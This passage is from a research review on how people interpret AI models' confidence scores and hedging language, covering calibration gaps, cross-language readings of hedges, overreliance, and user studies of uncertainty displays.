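The calibration gap is the difference in ECE between readers' confidence and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC. Both were about 0.16 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 0.02, partly because the model's confidence was too low, but its discrimination gap of 0.19 was the largest among the three models.

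The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gaps. The researchers spread the questions over all levels of the models' internal confidence, so the selection included many that the models got wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 63 percent of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85 percent of the 5,000 questions they were drawn from. A reader who expects a model to be right 85 percent of the time would look overconfident on this selection.

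In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its internal confidence. The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest).

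To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that, so an answer with confidence 0.46 would get "I am not sure". Matching closed 71 percent of GPT-3.5's calibration gap and 65 percent of its discrimination gap. For PaLM 2, it closed 48 and 35 percent of these gaps, respectively. For GPT-4o mini, it halved the discrimination gap and brought the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) below the model's.

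These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the thresholds and to measure the gains. For GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC averaged 0.65 and their ECE averaged 0.20 across all the thresholds tried, still better than with default explanations.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model but did not make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a reader which answer is right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they kept the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model's original answers to those questions. A warning is more useful when the reader can consult a document or an expert.

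The three models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A more accurate model could narrow the calibration gap without any change in wording, but that would not help readers find the remaining wrong answers.

### What hedges mean to different readers

People read different probabilities into the same hedge, such as "probably" or "I think". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) examined 560 expressions that GPT-5 mini wrote in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. For each expression, seven to ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi. For 11 percent of the expressions, including "I guess d", the readers' ranges split into groups that did not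 overlap.

Italian and Hindi readers gave higher probabilities to expressions of low certainty than English or German readers did, and Japanese readers gave lower probabilities to expressions of high certainty. The expressions were not translations of each other, so some of these differences may come from GPT-5 mini's choice of words. The researchers excluded six people whose readings were far from the intended level, which may have hidden some real variation.

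Terranova and colleagues tested confidence scores on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges converted to probabilities, and finally stated percentages.

This order does not carry over to free-form answers. In a smaller test with five models, which did not include stated percentages, the ECE was 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for token probabilities. Neither measure was usable. Their Brier scores were 0.41 and 0.49, while a constant confidence equal to the models' accuracy would have scored better, at about 0.19 and 0.20.

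Models and people also attach different probabilities to the same words, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions. If a model uses "unlikely" to convey 30 percent and readers take it as 20, they will underestimate the model's confidence in its answer. A developer who has a model turn percentages into phrases should therefore choose the phrases using the probabilities that readers assign to them.

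### Relying on wrong answers

Overreliance means acting on a model's answer when it is wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimated this risk in two steps. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions and include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer, then counted how often confidently worded answers were wrong. Then they showed difficult geography questions to bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese (45 per language pair). Each question came with the start of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

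| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk (the product) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese risk is 1.6 times the English one, but both figures cover only confidently worded answers. GPT-4o used confident wording for 42 percent of its English answers, so the risk from such wording is about 3.1 percent across all English answers. In Japanese, 59 percent of its expressions were hedges. If 20 percent of its Japanese answers were confidently worded, the risk from them would be 2.3 percent across all Japanese answers, below the English figure. At 40 percent, it would be 4.7 percent. The calculation also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones.

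Hedges gave less protection in Japanese, because the same people relied on hedged replies more often than they did in English. This does not necessarily conflict with the lower probabilities that Terranova and colleagues' Japanese readers gave to confident expressions. Those readers judged how sure the model seemed, while participants in the other study decided whether they would rely on it, and a reader can notice doubt and still accept the answer.

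Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which include no expression of confidence, even more than on confidently worded ones.

### Warning people about miscalibration

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a warning can make up for bad confidence scores. In the experiment, 252 people identified the city in a photograph, saw advice with a confidence percentage, and then decided again. The advice came from a scripted program, not a language model. It was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

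Without a warning, only about a quarter of the people who received miscalibrated advice noticed the miscalibration. Well-calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, overconfident advice by 7.2 and underconfident advice by 6.5.

The other half of the participants learned beforehand whether the program was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with miscalibrated advice now recognised the miscalibration. They also trusted the program's predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed.

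With the overconfident program, people followed wrong advice less often (32 percent of the time, down from 41) but rejected right advice more often (80 percent, up from 73). Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from 7.2. With the underconfident program, the warning and feedback made no significant difference to people's decisions. Correcting the scores before showing them therefore looks more promising than warning people about them, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback.

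### User studies published in 2026

There is still little evidence on how people read the confidence of the models they use in late 2026. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used answers from GPT-4o mini. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with four right and four wrong answers, and displayed uncertainty in one of three ways or not at all. These are the shares of answers that people accepted:

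| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 31 points |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Showing a score for each step reduced the share of questions for which people searched the web from 34 to 25 percent, so a display that looks informative can lead people to check less. The displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail alone does not explain these differences.

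*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American users of AI each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The data are from June 2025, and the answers were prepared examples. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.62 when the display showed low confidence, such as "30%", and only 3.77 when it showed high confidence, such as "85%". Differences in trust between the types of display disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

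Wording had a much stronger effect in Steyvers and colleagues' study than in Warren and colleagues'. Participants in the Steyvers study saw many answers with different levels of certainty, which makes "not sure" stand out, while those in the Warren study saw only one answer.

Differences in how people interpret a percentage may be another reason for the small effects. In interviews with eight other users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would make checking seem unnecessary.

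In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to people's confidence in their own decisions. People were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, at about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

### Choosing a number, a phrase or no answer

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback | Reasonable use |
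|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A developer can recalibrate it, and a reader can compare it with the cost of an error | Readers disagree about what it measures | Repeated decisions by people who know what it means |
| Phrase | It fits into the answer, and readers adjust to it readily when it varies | Its meaning varies between readers and languages | Everyday questions, with phrases tested on the intended readers |
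| Withheld answer | The reader cannot act on a wrong answer | The reader also loses right answers | Costly errors, when the reader has another source |

A numerical confidence score should come with a short definition, such as "about 8 in 10 answers with this score are right", but only after a test on real questions has shown the definition to be true. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust is not necessarily a disadvantage, because half the conditions showed a wrong answer.

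The exact wording of a hedge can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". Hedging can also make people more cautious overall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging lowered users' confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy.

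Whether to withhold an uncertain answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how readers treat doubtful answers. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and readers act on everything they see, it is better to withhold answers with a 60 percent chance of being right. If readers reliably check answers marked as doubtful, it may be better to show them with a clear warning and a source.

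Before choosing how to display confidence, a developer can randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without the display, and measure how often they accept right and wrong answers. A useful display increases the difference between the two rates. If both rise, the display makes the model more persuasive, and if both fall by the same amount, it only makes people more suspicious. Each person should see enough answers to notice the confidence vary, and the test should record whether they still open the sources.
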